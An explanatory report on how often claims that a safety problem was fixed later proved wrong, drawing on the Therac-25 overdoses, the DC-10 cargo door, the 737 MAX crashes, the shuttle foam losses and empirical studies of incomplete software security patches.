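# How often public claims that a safety problem was solved later proved wrong

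## What counts as a claim that a safety problem was solved, and what counts as its failure

When a product, a computer program or a medicine turns out to harm people, the organisation behind it usually changes something and then tells the public that it has dealt with the problem. Aircraft makers, software companies, health regulators and artificial intelligence (AI) companies all do this. A *solved claim* is a public statement that someone has removed a named safety problem or reduced it to an acceptable level. The *fix* is the change on which the claim rests, such as a redesigned part, a few new lines of code, a warning on a label or a retrained model. Many solved claims hold up, but some fail, and knowing how often they fail would help people decide how far to trust the next one. Counting failures requires rules, because people use the word "fixed" loosely and the same later accident can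 refute one claim but not another.

### How much the claim says

Suppose a company sells gas heaters for homes. In cold weather, a rubber seal in some of them cracks and lets carbon monoxide into the room. After several poisonings, the company redesigns the seal, and its press office must choose how to describe the change.

| Strength of claim | Invented example | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
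| "We have taken steps" | "We have taken steps to address carbon monoxide in our heaters." | Proof that the company did nothing |
| "We have reduced it" | "The new seal cuts leaks by 80 percent." | Leak rates from before and after the change that show a smaller drop |
| "We have fixed it" | "We have fixed the leaking seal." | The seal leaking again in ordinary use |
| "It cannot happen" | "With the new seal, a leak is impossible." | A single leak, even one that a laboratory provoked |

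The claim in each row could be proved wrong by more evidence than the claim in the row above it. "We have taken steps" is hard to disprove because it would be true of a company that had only printed a new leaflet, even if every heater leaked. Strictly, it is not a claim that the problem was solved, since it doesn't state a result. A researcher who counts many such statements as solved claims will find a low failure rate, because almost nothing could have shown them wrong.

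A company that says "We have reduced the risk" is claiming to have solved the problem only if it also says, or plainly implies, that the remaining risk is acceptable. One more poisoning does not refute the claim of a reduction. If fifty heaters a year leaked before the change and ten a year leak after it, with the same number in use, that claim is true, even though ten households a year are still exposed to gas.

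Careful engineers seldom claim that a failure is impossible. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could support what they say about their systems, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) call for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood evidence and arguments can raise or lower. They distinguish this loose sense of "verify" from formal verification, which seeks a mathematical proof that a technical claim is true. Even a proof gives certainty only under certain assumptions. For example, a proof that a seal holds up to a given pressure does not apply if it assumes a straight pipe and the installer bent it.

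A claim can therefore be scored only against what was claimed. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which keeps a public catalogue of known software security flaws, or *vulnerabilities*, applies this principle in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Under these rules, a physical attack on a device normally does not count as a vulnerability, but it can count if the product has a security feature, a policy or a "supported claim" that is meant to defend against that attack. Bypassing an inherently imperfect detection method normally does not count either, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented.

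This principle favours companies that promise little. Someone who cares more about the poisonings than about the press office's honesty will want to record the harm as well, whatever the wording was. Vague claims are also hard to judge. "We have fixed it" leaves open which models, under what conditions and for how long. A fair reading is what an ordinary customer would have understood at the time, which may be much broader than the narrowest reading a lawyer could defend later.

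### Five ways a claim can be wrong

The clearest failure is a *recurrence*, when the same harm or fault appears again after the fix, such as a replacement seal that cracks in its second winter.

An *incomplete fix* closes part of the problem but leaves another route to the same harm open. For example, the company strengthens the seal at the front of the heater, where customers had reported leaks, while an identical seal at the back keeps cracking. Security researchers have defined this kind of failure carefully because attackers look for the routes that a fix leaves open. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, written for Google's Project Zero security team, treats a *patch*, the change to a program's code that is supposed to remove a vulnerability, as complete only if it is both correct and comprehensive. A correct patch no longer allows any exploitation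 of the vulnerability, and a comprehensive patch applies the correction everywhere it is needed, including to close variants of the flaw. According to Stone, companies often fall short by blocking only the path demonstrated in the bug report. This leaves the *root cause*, the underlying fault that produces the harm, in place.

A *regressive fix* introduces a new fault or harm. For example, a redesigned seal might hold but give off toxic fumes when hot. Whether this makes the claim false is arguable, since "we have fixed the leaking seal" is still literally true. Regressive fixes belong in a count of failures because customers take a safety announcement to mean they can keep using the product, but the count should list them in a separate column.

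Researchers disagree about what counts as a failed fix. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, distinguish patches that leave the vulnerability partly open from patches that introduce new bugs. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), a study of the Linux kernel, uses the label "incorrect fix" both for patches that fail to cure the original fault and for patches that add a new one. Two teams could therefore count different numbers of failures in the same set of patches without either making a mistake.

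A sound fix also fails if people don't install it. *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a report to Congress from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, finds that a weighted average of 65.8 percent of vehicles were repaired in recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The rate is around 87 percent for vehicles up to three years old and falls as they age. Manufacturers must notify owners and offer the repair free, but federal law does not require owners to have it done. Some of the unrepaired cars have been scrapped or taken abroad, so probably less than a third of recalled vehicles are still on American roads with the defect. That share is still large enough that a claim to have designed a repair should not be treated as a claim to have solved the problem. Software fixes can also be slow to reach users. Beer (2022), of Project Zero, points out that a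 component's supplier can release a fix well before the device makers that use the component pass the fix on to their customers.

Finally, the evidence may not support the number in the claim. Say the company tested ten heaters with the new seal, found no leak, and announced that it had eliminated leaks. If one new heater in four still leaked, a test of ten would miss the problem about 6 percent of the time (0.75 to the tenth power). So the test makes a leak rate of one in four unlikely, but it provides almost no evidence about a rate of one in a hundred, which would mean ten thousand leaking heaters in a product with a million buyers. An unsupported number may turn out to be right by luck. The company still had no grounds for claiming it, so a careful tally records unsupported claims separately from false ones.

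### A failed fix or a new problem

If the heater's power cable later catches fire, that does not disprove the company's claim about the seal, because the announcement did not cover cables. The fire is a second safety problem, which may reflect badly on the company's engineering.

Most disputes are over less clear cases, and one usable test for them comes from how American regulators decide whether scattered car incidents belong together. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes a "common fault condition", which means the same or a similar part, the same or a similar way of failing, and similar conditions leading up to the failure. A new seal that cracks in the cold meets all three criteria, and the burning cable meets none. If carbon monoxide now escapes through a blocked flue, the harm is the same but the part is different, so whether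 the claim failed depends on its wording. The blocked flue would disprove "Our heaters no longer put carbon monoxide into your home" but not "We have fixed the leaking seal".

Under the CVE Program's rules, the organisations that number vulnerabilities for its catalogue should normally give two flaws separate numbers if one could be fixed without fixing the other. If an organisation cannot tell, it should assign one number. When a fix is incomplete, the organisation may treat the remaining danger as a new vulnerability or keep it under the old number. Many of these organisations make the products concerned, so a researcher who counts failed fixes by looking for reused numbers is relying partly on how a company chose to describe its own mistake.

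A fix can also stop working because circumstances change. Under the CVE rules, an existing encryption method that becomes insecure because of advances in computing power can count as a new vulnerability. Such an advance would disprove a claim that nobody could ever break the method, but not a claim that it was adequate for the computers of the day, so it would be odd to score the two claims alike.

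Counts can also overstate failures by treating every second patch as proof that the first one failed. Qi and colleagues manually examined 1,646 catalogue entries that listed more than one patch for a single vulnerability. In 830 of them, developers had applied a fix to other versions of the program or to related projects. In 128, the extra changes included documentation, such as a change log note, and in 16, developers had released a temporary fix before the proper one. An incomplete fix appeared in 641 entries, and a fix that introduced a bug appeared in 119. Because an entry could fall into several categories, at most 760 of the 1,646, or 46 percent, involved a defective fix. Counting every second patch as a failure would have more than doubled the true count.

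### Why a list of failures gives no rate

The *base rate* is the share of a defined group of solved claims that later proved wrong. A list of failures isn't enough to calculate it. We also need the *denominator*, the total number of claims in the group, including those that held up. Suppose someone who follows safety can name 20 fixes that failed. If companies in that field announced 40 fixes over the period, half of them failed, and it is sensible to assume that the next announcement is as likely to be wrong as right. If they announced 4,000, the same 20 failures amount to half of one percent.

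Memory is a poor source for that denominator because a fix that works produces nothing to report, while one that fails may lead to an inquest, a lawsuit and a television documentary. Official reporting schemes have a milder form of the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm that people suspect a drug has caused, but according to its *Drug Adverse Event Overview*, the reports cannot show how common the harm is. The agency does not hear about every event, and both publicity and the length of time a drug has been on sale affect what people report. NHTSA investigators rank suspected car defects by a normalised rate over a defined period, since a popular model will collect more complaints than a rare one even if it is safer.

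Some distortions make fixes look more reliable than they are. Suppose that companies announced 3,000 of the 4,000 fixes in the earlier example within the past year, and that failures in that field take about two years to come to light. All 20 known failures then come from the older 1,000 fixes, because the newer ones have had too little time for failures to appear. The failure rate among fixes old enough to judge is 2 percent, four times the first figure. Some of the older fixes may also have failed without anyone checking. NHTSA handles a related timing problem by waiting for at least five quarters of reports before it treats a recall as mature enough to judge how many cars owners have had repaired. There is no equivalent convention for announcements that a company has solved a problem, so a low failure rate among recent claims is weak evidence that they are sound.

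Even with a good denominator, somebody has to decide which past claims resemble the new one and so belong in its *reference class*. For the heater, the class might be all repairs to household goods, all repairs to gas appliances, this company's earlier repairs, or repairs that no outsider had tested before the announcement. Each would give its own base rate. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. A narrow class resembles the case at hand more closely but may contain only five or six examples, too few to give a stable rate. A broad class has more examples but includes cases that have little to do with gas. Because measured failure rates differ widely between fields, the choice of class can change the answer a lot. It is still better to make the choice openly than to skip it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who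 judge a plan by its own details, without looking at how similar plans turned out, tend to be too optimistic. A company announcing its own fix is in the same position.

Five kinds of evidence help show how often claims that a safety problem was solved prove wrong. Accident investigations explain in detail how a fix failed, but they can't give a failure rate because they cover only cases where something went wrong. Counts of software patches cover thousands of fixes and come closest to counting every fix, including the ones that worked. Regulators' follow-up shows how well fixes to drugs, medical devices and vehicles work over years of ordinary use. A laboratory *retest*, in which someone other than the maker checks the fix, can show that a defence breaks, but not how often people break it in practice. Observing AI products in use shows what problems customers run into, but the record is still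 short.

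## Accident investigations: a radiation machine, an airliner door and the space shuttle's foam

When a second accident follows a fix, investigators can compare what the maker announced after the first with the wreckage, maintenance records and letters between engineers and regulators. Three cases, from medicine, aviation and spaceflight, are documented well enough to show what an organisation claimed, what it changed and what happened next.

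### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files. It is a scholarly account because nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*.

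The machine worked in two modes. For shallow tumours it fired a weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper ones it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target, which turned the electrons into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened the X-rays out. A turntable rotated the equipment for each mode into the path of the beam. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing weakened or spread it before it reached the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that physically block an unsafe operation) to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

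On July 26, 1985, a woman came to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, for her 24th treatment. The machine stopped after five seconds, and the display showed that it had delivered no dose. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, and operators normally pressed a key to proceed. The operator did so after each of the first four stops, and the machine shut itself down on the fifth. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads. She died of her cancer that November. The autopsy noted that, had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation damage.

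AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected one of the three microswitches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer, and when they simulated switch errors, they found that a single wrong signal could leave the position ambiguous. They changed the design so that the computer could still work out the position if any one switch failed, and they added a software check on the turntable's movement. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis of the hazard rate showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Yet in its final report on the accident to the FDA, which regulates medical devices, the company wrote that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause".

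It is unclear how AECL arrived at the factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner suggest that someone may have combined the failure probabilities of a microswitch and other safeguards, and left out software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had similarly excluded programming errors when it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. At best, the factor of 100,000 described how well AECL had dealt with a fault it had guessed at.

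Others wanted broader changes. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator requested one in November. The regulator also wanted the machine to shut down completely after a dose error, so that operators could not continue by pressing one key. AECL reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three and did not install the device.

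The claim also made the next accident harder to recognise. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, had the modifications in place by September 1985. In December a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff looked for other causes, and even X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the pattern of the burn. According to Leveson and Turner, the hospital's physicist later said the staff had not suspected an overdose because AECL had promised such a large improvement in safety. When the hospital asked AECL, a supervisor there replied in February 1986 that no malfunction of the machine could have caused the damage. The staff recorded the cause as unknown.

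The first software fault was discovered at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up to correct it and quickly returned to the bottom of the screen. The machine gave the patient an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about one centimetre across, while the display showed an underdose. He died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and one of them reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital resumed treatment on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal dose.

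The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will. It depended on how fast she typed. Programmers call this kind of fault a *race condition*, because the outcome depends on the order in which tasks running at the same time happen to finish. It unfolded as follows:

1. The operator reached the bottom of the screen. One part of the program treated the prescription as complete and loaded the beam settings for X-rays.
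2. The program began setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds and involved a series of short delays.
3. During each delay the program should have checked whether the operator had gone back to edit the prescription. A programming mistake switched this check off after the first delay.
4. The operator changed "x" to "e" within the eight seconds. A different part of the program read the new letter and moved the turntable to the electron position.
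5. The machine now had X-ray settings for the beam and electron equipment in its path, and the software apparently contained no check for such a mismatch.

The second fault caused another overdose at Yakima, on January 17, 1987. The operator had put the turntable in a third position, used only for shining a light on the patient to show where the beam would fall. Before he finished setting up, a test routine in the program ran several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each run. If the counter was not zero, the program checked the turntable's position before allowing treatment. But the counter occupied a single byte of memory, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th run it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments. The beam came on at full energy with no target in its path, and the patient may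 have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86. He died in April from complications of the overdose. To correct the fault, AECL changed the program to set the counter to a fixed nonzero value on every run.

The microswitch redesign could not have prevented either the Tyler or the Yakima accident. It made the signal for the turntable's position more reliable, but at Tyler the turntable was where the latest instruction had sent it, and the error was in the beam settings. At Yakima the program did not use the position signal when it mattered. An FDA official thought the Hamilton overdose had probably happened in the same way as the Yakima one. Leveson and Turner treat that as speculation, though they consider a software error more likely than a failed switch.

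AECL made a second sweeping claim between the Tyler and Yakima accidents. In September 1986 it told the FDA that its planned corrections would improve "machine safety by many orders of magnitude" and virtually eliminate lethal doses of the kind delivered at Tyler. The January overdose at Yakima does not disprove this, because the hospital had not yet received the changes. An AECL manager maintained that they would have prevented the overdose. In February 1987 an FDA official wrote that the plan could reasonably be expected to fix the Tyler fault, but that he was not as confident about the system as a whole.

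That month regulators in both countries had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. The company's revised plan included a circuit to cut off the beam after one excessive pulse, an independent sensor for the turntable and a hardware interlock. The older Therac-20, which had the same editing fault, provides the best evidence that these protections mattered more than any single software correction. At the University of Chicago, new students' erratic typing tripped fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 as often as three times a week, but the fault hurt nobody because the protective circuits kept the beam off. Leveson and Turner list no further Therac-25 overdoses after January 1987. With only eleven machines, however, a few years without an overdose would be weak evidence on their own that the changes worked.

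### The DC-10 cargo door and the 737 MAX

On June 12, 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. The cargo hold lost pressure at once while the cabin above was still pressurised, and the cabin floor partly collapsed. Cables that controlled the tail and one engine ran through the floor beams, and several broke or jammed. The crew managed to land. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA near Windsor* (1973).

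Four latches held the door closed by hooking around rollers on the door sill. An electric actuator drove them through a linkage that had to travel slightly past its centre point. Beyond that point, air pressure on the door could not push the linkage back. If the linkage stopped short, the pressure acted through it on the two bolts that fastened the actuator to the door. The manufacturer estimated that a pressure difference of about 4.5 pounds per square inch was then enough to break the bolts.

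The designers had tried to make a half-latched door obvious. Pulling down the outside handle slid a lock pin behind each latch, closed a small vent door and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins would hit them and the handle would stick. The vent door would then stay open and keep the aircraft from pressurising. These safeguards depended on the parts not bending. The agent who closed the door in Detroit had trouble with the handle and forced it down with his knee. In later tests at McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, a force of about 120 pounds bent the tube that moved the pins. The handle then folded away and the vent door closed with no pin engaged, and the bent tube pressed the switch that turned off the warning light.

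On July 6, 1972, the NTSB made two recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One was to make it physically impossible to close the handle and the vent door unless the pins were fully engaged. The other was to install vents between the cabin and the hold, so that losing a door would not collapse the floor. The FAA's administrator replied the next day that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flying hours and would install two of the manufacturer's modifications within 300 hours, but that complete venting might not be feasible. On a strict reading, he claimed only that the FAA and the airlines were taking steps.

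The FAA had drafted an airworthiness directive, an order that aircraft operators must obey. According to the FAA's later account, McDonnell Douglas proposed using service bulletins instead, which are a manufacturer's instructions to its customers, and the agency agreed. Airlines could delay acting on bulletins. When the Windsor accident happened, American Airlines had not yet acted on one from two weeks earlier that recommended heavier wiring for the latch actuators. Another bulletin called for a support plate that would stop anyone from forcing the handle down over half-closed latches.

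On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London. At about 11,000 feet the same door came off, the floor gave way and the control cables to the tail broke. The aircraft crashed 77 seconds later in the forest of Ermenonville, killing all 346 people on board. According to the maintenance records, McDonnell Douglas had installed the support plate before delivery. When investigators recovered the door, they found no plate, only some rough grinding where someone had begun the work. The lock pins and the switch that controlled the cockpit light were also out of adjustment.

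Accounts differ on whether anyone forced the handle in Paris. The FAA describes a suspicion that someone did, as at Detroit. The man who closed the door said he had noticed nothing unusual, and French investigators found that a door with the same faulty adjustments would close without excessive force. If they were right, the incomplete modification had left this door easier to close wrongly than a door that only lacked the plate. Ground staff could check the pins through a small window, but it was too narrow to make this easy, and nobody looked through it that day.

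Whether a binding directive would have saved the aircraft is also uncertain. The FAA doubts it, because the records already showed the work as complete. The French commission of inquiry recommended directives whenever safety is at serious risk, and it judged the door modifications inadequate in any case. Its argument is stronger for the floor. A false maintenance entry could hide an unrepaired latch, but large enough vents would have protected the control cables whatever state the door was in. *La porte de soute du DC-10*, from the French investigation bureau BEA, identifies the same venting problem in both accidents, with a lightly loaded floor in 1972 and a heavily loaded one in 1974. The empty seats on the 1972 flight were part of the reason everyone survived at Windsor.

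Four days after the Paris crash, the FAA made the bulletins mandatory. It required a new locking system later that month, and in 1975 it ordered stronger floors on the DC-10 and three other wide-body families. It did not review the cargo doors on other types until 1989, when a door opened on a United Airlines Boeing 747 near Hawaii and nine passengers were lost at sea. The NTSB concluded that Boeing and the FAA had been slow to act after a cargo door opened on a Pan Am 747 in 1987.

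After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA issued a binding directive, but it did not prevent a second. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after flight-control software responding to one faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond. The software stayed unchanged while Boeing worked on a redesign and told the public that the aircraft was safe. In December the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a change to the software, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, a figure that investigators for the US House Transportation Committee later made public. The agency still allowed flights to continue. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Its pilots had cut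 the electric power to the tail's trim system, as the instructions required, but could not then move the trim by hand, so they turned the power back on. The FAA's estimate shows that the agency did not regard the new instructions as a lasting solution. However, the estimate covered decades and did not predict a crash within five months, and officials expected the redesign to arrive before another crash.

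### The space shuttle's foam

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its seven crew members. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the front edge of the left wing. It came from a *bipod ramp*, a wedge of foam that workers sprayed by hand over a fitting where struts joined the tank to the shuttle.

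NASA had already tried to solve this problem. The Return to Flight Task Group, a panel that assessed NASA's work after the accident, recounts that engineers in the early 1990s blamed defects in the bond between two kinds of foam near the ramp. After a flight in June 1992, NASA changed the spraying technique. The change appeared to have worked until October 2002, when a ramp lost foam again, two flights before *Columbia*'s last. The left ramp had shed foam on nearly 10 percent of the 72 missions for which pictures showed the ramp. NASA could not tell whether it had shed foam on about 30 percent of all missions, because they launched at night or the camera missed the area. NASA therefore had incomplete evidence of whether its repair had fixed an occasional fault.

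After the accident NASA removed the bipod ramps and installed electric heaters to keep ice off the exposed fittings. It also changed how workers applied foam at the flange where the hydrogen tank meets the middle section of the external tank. It kept the *protuberance air load (PAL) ramps*, two long wedges of hand-sprayed foam that shielded cables and pipes on the tank from the airflow. These ramps had lost foam on two early flights, but engineers knew of no loss since a design change soon afterwards. NASA replaced the front 10 feet of the 38-foot ramp on the hydrogen tank to reach the flange beneath it, and left the rest.

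Early in 2005, NASA's shuttle managers said publicly that some foam would always come off, but that they were certain they had eliminated the type of debris that destroyed *Columbia*. Officials expected no piece of foam shed on the next launch to be larger than a big marshmallow. According to the news article *NASA Delivers Next Fuel Tank for Shuttle*, Sandy Coleman, who managed the tank project, called the new tank "the safest, most reliable tank we have ever built".

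The Task Group was more cautious, concluding on June 27, 2005, a month before the launch, that NASA had not met the accident board's recommendation on debris. The tank's engineers had kept within the debris limits set for them, but later work showed that the limits were based on an overestimate of what the shuttle could withstand. The Task Group agreed that the danger was much smaller than before, and a minority of members thought that NASA had done what the board intended. NASA formally accepted the remaining risk.

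*Discovery* lifted off on July 26. A piece of foam about 36 inches long and 11 inches wide came off the hydrogen tank's PAL ramp 127 seconds into the flight, according to NASA's *Return to Flight External Tank, ET-119*. It weighed about a pound and missed the shuttle. NASA's *External Tank Tiger Team Interim Report* (2005), written by a group the agency formed after the flight, traced the foam to the rear part of the ramp, which workers had not replaced.

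The redesign was an incomplete fix. The claim about the size of the debris covered the whole tank, and it was wrong. This could be called a new problem because the bipod ramps no longer existed, but the faults had a lot in common, including hand-sprayed foam and the chance of a large piece striking the shuttle during launch. Spaceflight Now reported that engineers had considered removing the PAL ramps before the flight.

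Foam also came off the repaired areas. A piece six or seven inches long broke away at the reworked flange, and another left a seven-by-eight-inch hole near one of the redesigned bipod fittings. Engineers who spoke to FlightGlobal were more worried by the damage at the bipod than by the loss of the larger piece, because workers were supposed to have applied the bipod foam with a new and well-understood process. NASA later concluded that nitrogen had probably leaked through the wiring of the bipod heaters, turned to liquid under the cold foam and expanded back into gas during the climb, pushing the foam off. If so, this part of the redesign was a regressive fix, because the heater system that replaced the ramp created a new way for foam to come loose.

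NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, pointed out that the agency had always described its first two flights after the accident as tests. "The cameras worked well", he said, in remarks quoted in Astronomy's *NASA grounds shuttle fleet again*. "The foam did not." His defence is partly fair, because the improved cameras gave engineers a far better view of foam losses than on many earlier flights, but the prediction about marshmallows was still wrong. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme's manager, was more direct. *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005) quotes him as telling a conference that "we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss" and that NASA had been lucky.

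NASA again stopped flying the shuttle. Its review group recommended replacing the PAL ramps along their whole length with better-applied foam. Managers later decided to remove the ramps altogether, after wind tunnel tests indicated that the cables and pipes could withstand the airflow without them. This took 37 pounds of foam off the tank for the next flight, in July 2006. With the ramps gone, NASA's claim to have dealt with that source of foam was much easier to defend than a claim to have sprayed it better. NASA left in place the smaller *ice/frost ramps*, some of which had also lost foam on *Discovery*'s flight, because it judged that an untested redesign might add more uncertainty than it removed. The shuttle flew 21 more missions after that flight, until it retired in 2011, without losing another crew.

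### What investigations can and cannot establish

Investigators can explain a failure in physical detail that accident counts lack. Because they know how a one-byte counter behaves, or how much force bends a tube, they can tell whether a fix could have worked. They can also establish who knew what, and when. AECL's staff told the Tyler hospital in March 1986 that they knew of no overdoses, although the company had investigated one at Hamilton the previous summer. The FAA had the Windsor findings 20 months before the Paris crash. Investigators can use dated letters and drafts to distinguish honest mistakes from claims that the people making them had reason to doubt.

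Even a thorough investigation may not find the cause. Nobody has established what happened at Hamilton, and the Return to Flight Task Group notes that neither NASA nor the accident board determined the root cause of the foam loss that destroyed *Columbia*. Evidence can also be lost before investigators examine it. By the time anyone recognised the striped burn at Yakima as abnormal, the hospital had thrown away the trays that might have explained it. Each shuttle tank was lost after launch, so engineers had to work from photographs.

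These cases can't give a failure rate, because each was included because a fix failed. Investigators also don't see a representative sample of failures. Leveson and Turner cite congressional auditors who found that the FDA learned of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The editing fault in the Therac-20 blew fuses for years before a physicist connected it with the deaths in Texas.

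The accident board found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 shuttle missions with usable pictures. This is the closest any of the three cases comes to a rate, but it measures how often flights lost foam. Calculating how often NASA's fixes failed would require a count of every safety fix the agency made to the shuttle.

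## Counts of software security patches that did not close the hole

Accident investigators mainly see the repairs that failed, but for many computer programs, researchers can also see the ones that worked. Developers of *open-source* software, which anyone may read and copy, store every change to the code, including each patch for a vulnerability, as a *commit* with its date, its author and usually a short note on its purpose.

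The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details to entries in the CVE catalogue, often including links to the commits meant to fix a flaw. Each of these patches can count as a public claim that the flaw was fixed, even though few come with a press release, because a user will reasonably take a link labelled "patch" to mean that.

### Patches that needed another patch

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017), one of the first large counts, covered 3,094 vulnerabilities from 682 open-source projects and the 4,080 commits linked to them in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NVD staff rarely revisit an entry after publishing it, so its list of patches can miss a later repair. Li and Paxson therefore searched each project's history for further commits whose notes mentioned the vulnerability's catalogue number or the original patch.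 This raised the share of vulnerabilities with more than one commit from 11.5 percent to 22 percent.

Many holes had several commits because developers had split one repair into parts, not because the first patch had failed. Li and Paxson therefore set aside the cases in which all the commits arrived within 24 hours. They read a random sample of 50 of the remaining 440 cases. The first patch had left the hole partly open in 26 of them and had introduced a new error in 17. They then assumed that the same proportions held for the other 390 cases.

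| Step | Vulnerabilities | Share of all 3,094 |
|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities in the study | 3,094 | 100% |
| More than one commit | 682 | 22.0% |
| Of these, all commits within 24 hours | 242 | 7.8% |
| Left to explain | 440 | 14.2% |
| Estimated incomplete (26 of 50, or 52%, of the 440) | about 229 | 7.4% |
| Estimated regressive (17 of 50, or 34%, of the 440) | about 150 | 4.8% |

The study found that about 7 percent of fixes were incomplete and about 5 percent were regressive. Four of the 50 cases had both faults, so adding the two figures would count those cases twice. Counting each case once gives 39 defective fixes in the sample, or about 11 percent of all the vulnerabilities. Allowing for chance in a sample this small, the true share of incomplete fixes could be anywhere from about 5 to 9 percent.

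The true rates are probably higher, since the method misses some failures. It finds a second patch only if the developer mentioned the first one or the catalogue number. The data end in December 2016, so patches made shortly before then had little time to fail. The method also misses holes that are still open but that nobody has noticed, because they have no second patch.

Developers took a median of 181.5 days, about six months, to correct an incomplete fix. For regressive fixes, which break something else, the median was 33 days, perhaps because users complain quickly. More than half of the vulnerabilities had a public patch over a week before anyone announced the flaw, so an attacker may see a weak patch before most users know there is a problem.

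It is unclear whether security patches fail more often than other repairs. Li and Paxson cite two older counts of ordinary bug fixes. Gu and colleagues found that 9 percent were bad in three Java projects, and Yin and colleagues found that 15 to 25 percent were faulty in several variants of the Linux operating system. Both figures are at least as high as the security figures, but Li and Paxson decline to draw a conclusion because their own method undercounts. Security patches are smaller, with a median of 7 changed lines against 16 for other fixes, but small patches can also be incomplete. Most of the incomplete Linux fixes in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* were small.

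*A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches* (Woo, Choi and Lee, 2025) found that 476 of 8,100 patches, or 5.9 percent, later needed at least one more patch. It called these patches "unreliable". Because reading patches by hand limits how many a team can check, the researchers used a program to search for failures. They began with 236 pairs of patches in which the first was already publicly acknowledged to be incomplete. In 169 of those pairs, the second patch reworked lines that the first had changed. The program looked for the same pattern in the history of the 8,100 patches, which came from 2,538 projects, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

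The 5.9 percent figure is close to Li and Paxson's 7 percent partly by luck. Some of the later changes only tidied the code or helped it compile. Woo and colleagues could tie the follow-up to security for 239 of the patches, or 3 percent of the total. But the pattern was missing from 28 percent of the known pairs, so the program probably overlooked many failures. The count also leaves out incomplete fixes already identified in the public record.

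Because developers had corrected some of the 476 patches more than once, there were 557 pairs of a faulty patch and a later one. For 471 of these pairs, or 84.6 percent, the public vulnerability records did not show that the first patch needed another. Programmers often copy open-source code into their own products, and someone who copies the first patch has no reason to look for a second. Woo and colleagues found 302 pieces of incompletely patched code in the latest versions of 95 popular projects. The original developers had usually issued the second patch sooner, a median of 64 days after the first.

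The rate also depended heavily on the kind of software. More than 90 percent of the unreliable patches were in projects written in C or C++, which leave much of the memory management to the programmer, although these projects supplied only 55 percent of the patches studied. The failure rate was therefore nearly 10 percent for C and C++ and roughly 1 percent for the rest. For *cross-site scripting*, a common website flaw with well-known remedies, only 5 of 1,034 patches were unreliable. A single program, rdesktop, accounted for 114 of the 476 unreliable patches, so one project's practices can noticeably change an overall rate.

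The lowest rate comes from the largest group. Qi and colleagues started with 25,113 vulnerabilities that had open-source patches and read by hand the 1,646 records with several patches. The 641 incomplete fixes they found are 2.6 percent of the full group, and the 119 fixes that introduced bugs are 0.5 percent. Unlike Li and Paxson, they counted only patches listed in the NVD, so they would have missed a second patch that nobody reported to the database.

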